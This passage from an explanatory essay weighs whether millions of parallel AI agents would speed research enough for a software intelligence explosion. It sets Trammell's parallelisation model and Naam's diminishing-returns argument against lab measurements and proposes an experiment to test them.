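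Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, parallelisation technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide work and combine the results, such as accurate simulators and software for coordinating agents. The scarcer of the two, researchers or the means to use them, limits progress. Suppose λ is 0.7 but a laboratory can make good use of only 10,000 copies at once. A million copies would then work about 630 times as fast as one, compared with about 16,000 times without that limit. Better coordination could raise the limit once somebody invents it.

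This also affects forecasts in which the copies make themselves smarter. Bostrom thought any kind of superintelligence could eventually invent the others, so a large group of ordinary AI researchers might matter mainly because of what it builds. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.

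History gives some information about r but little about λ alone. But Trammell shows that a large enough r doesn't guarantee an explosion when parallel work is limited. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

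Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He calls this estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Naam's case against swarms

In his October 2026 essay on a million agents, Naam applies the idea of diminishing returns to swarms. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. A swarm can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he examined, the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly as agents were added, and sometimes seemed to stop. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest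 problems unless agents get much better at dividing those problems.

The speedups from AI teams are modest too. In Ord's analysis, four agents could finish in half the time of one, a λ of 0.5. Moonshot AI's swarms are about 4.5 times as fast as one agent, which would be a λ of about 0.33 if they used 100 agents. These tasks were already defined, so the speedups may not carry over to research.

Naam's comparison depends heavily on how he extends the curves. He plots them for up to a billion agents and counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, it reaches 2 units at 100 agents and 9 at a billion. A growth formula with a λ of 0.4 gives 3.5 units at 100 agents and about 2,600 at a billion. The two curves could be hard to tell apart at 100 agents in a small, noisy experiment, but they differ by a factor of almost 300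 at a billion.

The curves may also measure different things. The share of problems a team solves has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, but the rate of research has no such maximum. Once a team is almost certain to solve a problem, a thousand more agents will barely improve its chances. Those agents could work on other problems instead, and a growth model would include what they achieved there.

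Neither point makes the expansive forecasts reliable, because their supporters extrapolate just as far. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises them for applying the same growth formula well beyond the conditions economists have observed. Naam's best-supported claim is that more agents don't automatically make a group able to solve harder problems. He has little evidence about groups of millions, and he says he has less experimental data than he would like. He plans to test his predictions against newly released data from Anthropic.

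The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubted in his introduction that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models are improving so quickly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) also sets out the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam's general position. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each further step has cost more, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

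Patel reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check results and models can practise thousands of times. He thinks AIs are good at both because they are persistent and can connect ideas from distant fields. He cites the Navier–Stokes proof, where a swarm did solve a very hard problem. But OpenAI didn't report how well the same model would have done with fewer agents, so the example doesn't directly answer Naam. Checking a proof may also be easier than testing a new training method, which can take a long and expensive experiment.

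### More agents or better models

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Naam cites OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. With a λ that low, a million copies would do only about four times as much as one.

But this figure isn't an estimate of λ. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and more tokens don't provide them. Some of the extra tokens probably went to longer reasoning rather than more agents, and a researcher who plans more carefully might run fewer experiments and learn more from each. The figure is better evidence that computing activity can grow much faster than useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a similar weakness when it reports that the company's engineers ship eight times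 as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, because nobody knows how much faster that makes research.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Smith reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

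This suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but it doesn't separate the effect of more agents from that of better ones. If the doubling had come entirely from a larger research workforce, that workforce would have had to grow by a factor of 2.7 with a λ of 0.7, or 5.7 with a λ of 0.4. Anthropic could also have achieved the same doubling without adding agents, if the existing ones had become better at choosing experiments.

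OpenAI's figures on individual tasks better reflect the quality of its agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Running more copies on other tasks wouldn't raise this percentage, so most of the improvement probably came from better models and tools. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, and an agent may have started other agents to help with its task.

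Anthropic's search for software flaws comes closer to a controlled comparison. Using the same forum, a group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and a group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. If the number of flaws found rose as N^λ, where N is the number of agents, the weaker model would have needed about 14 times as many agents to catch up with a λ of 0.7, and more than 100 times as many with a λ of 0.4. Both estimates assume that the weaker agents could eventually find the same flaws, and no number of copies would have been enough if they were unable to find some of them.

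Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how much adding agents helps. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. They could then see when extra agents began to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delayed that point. If they repeated the experiment with a stronger model, they could also measure how many copies of the weaker model it takes to match the stronger one, and identify the problems on which no number of copies is enough.
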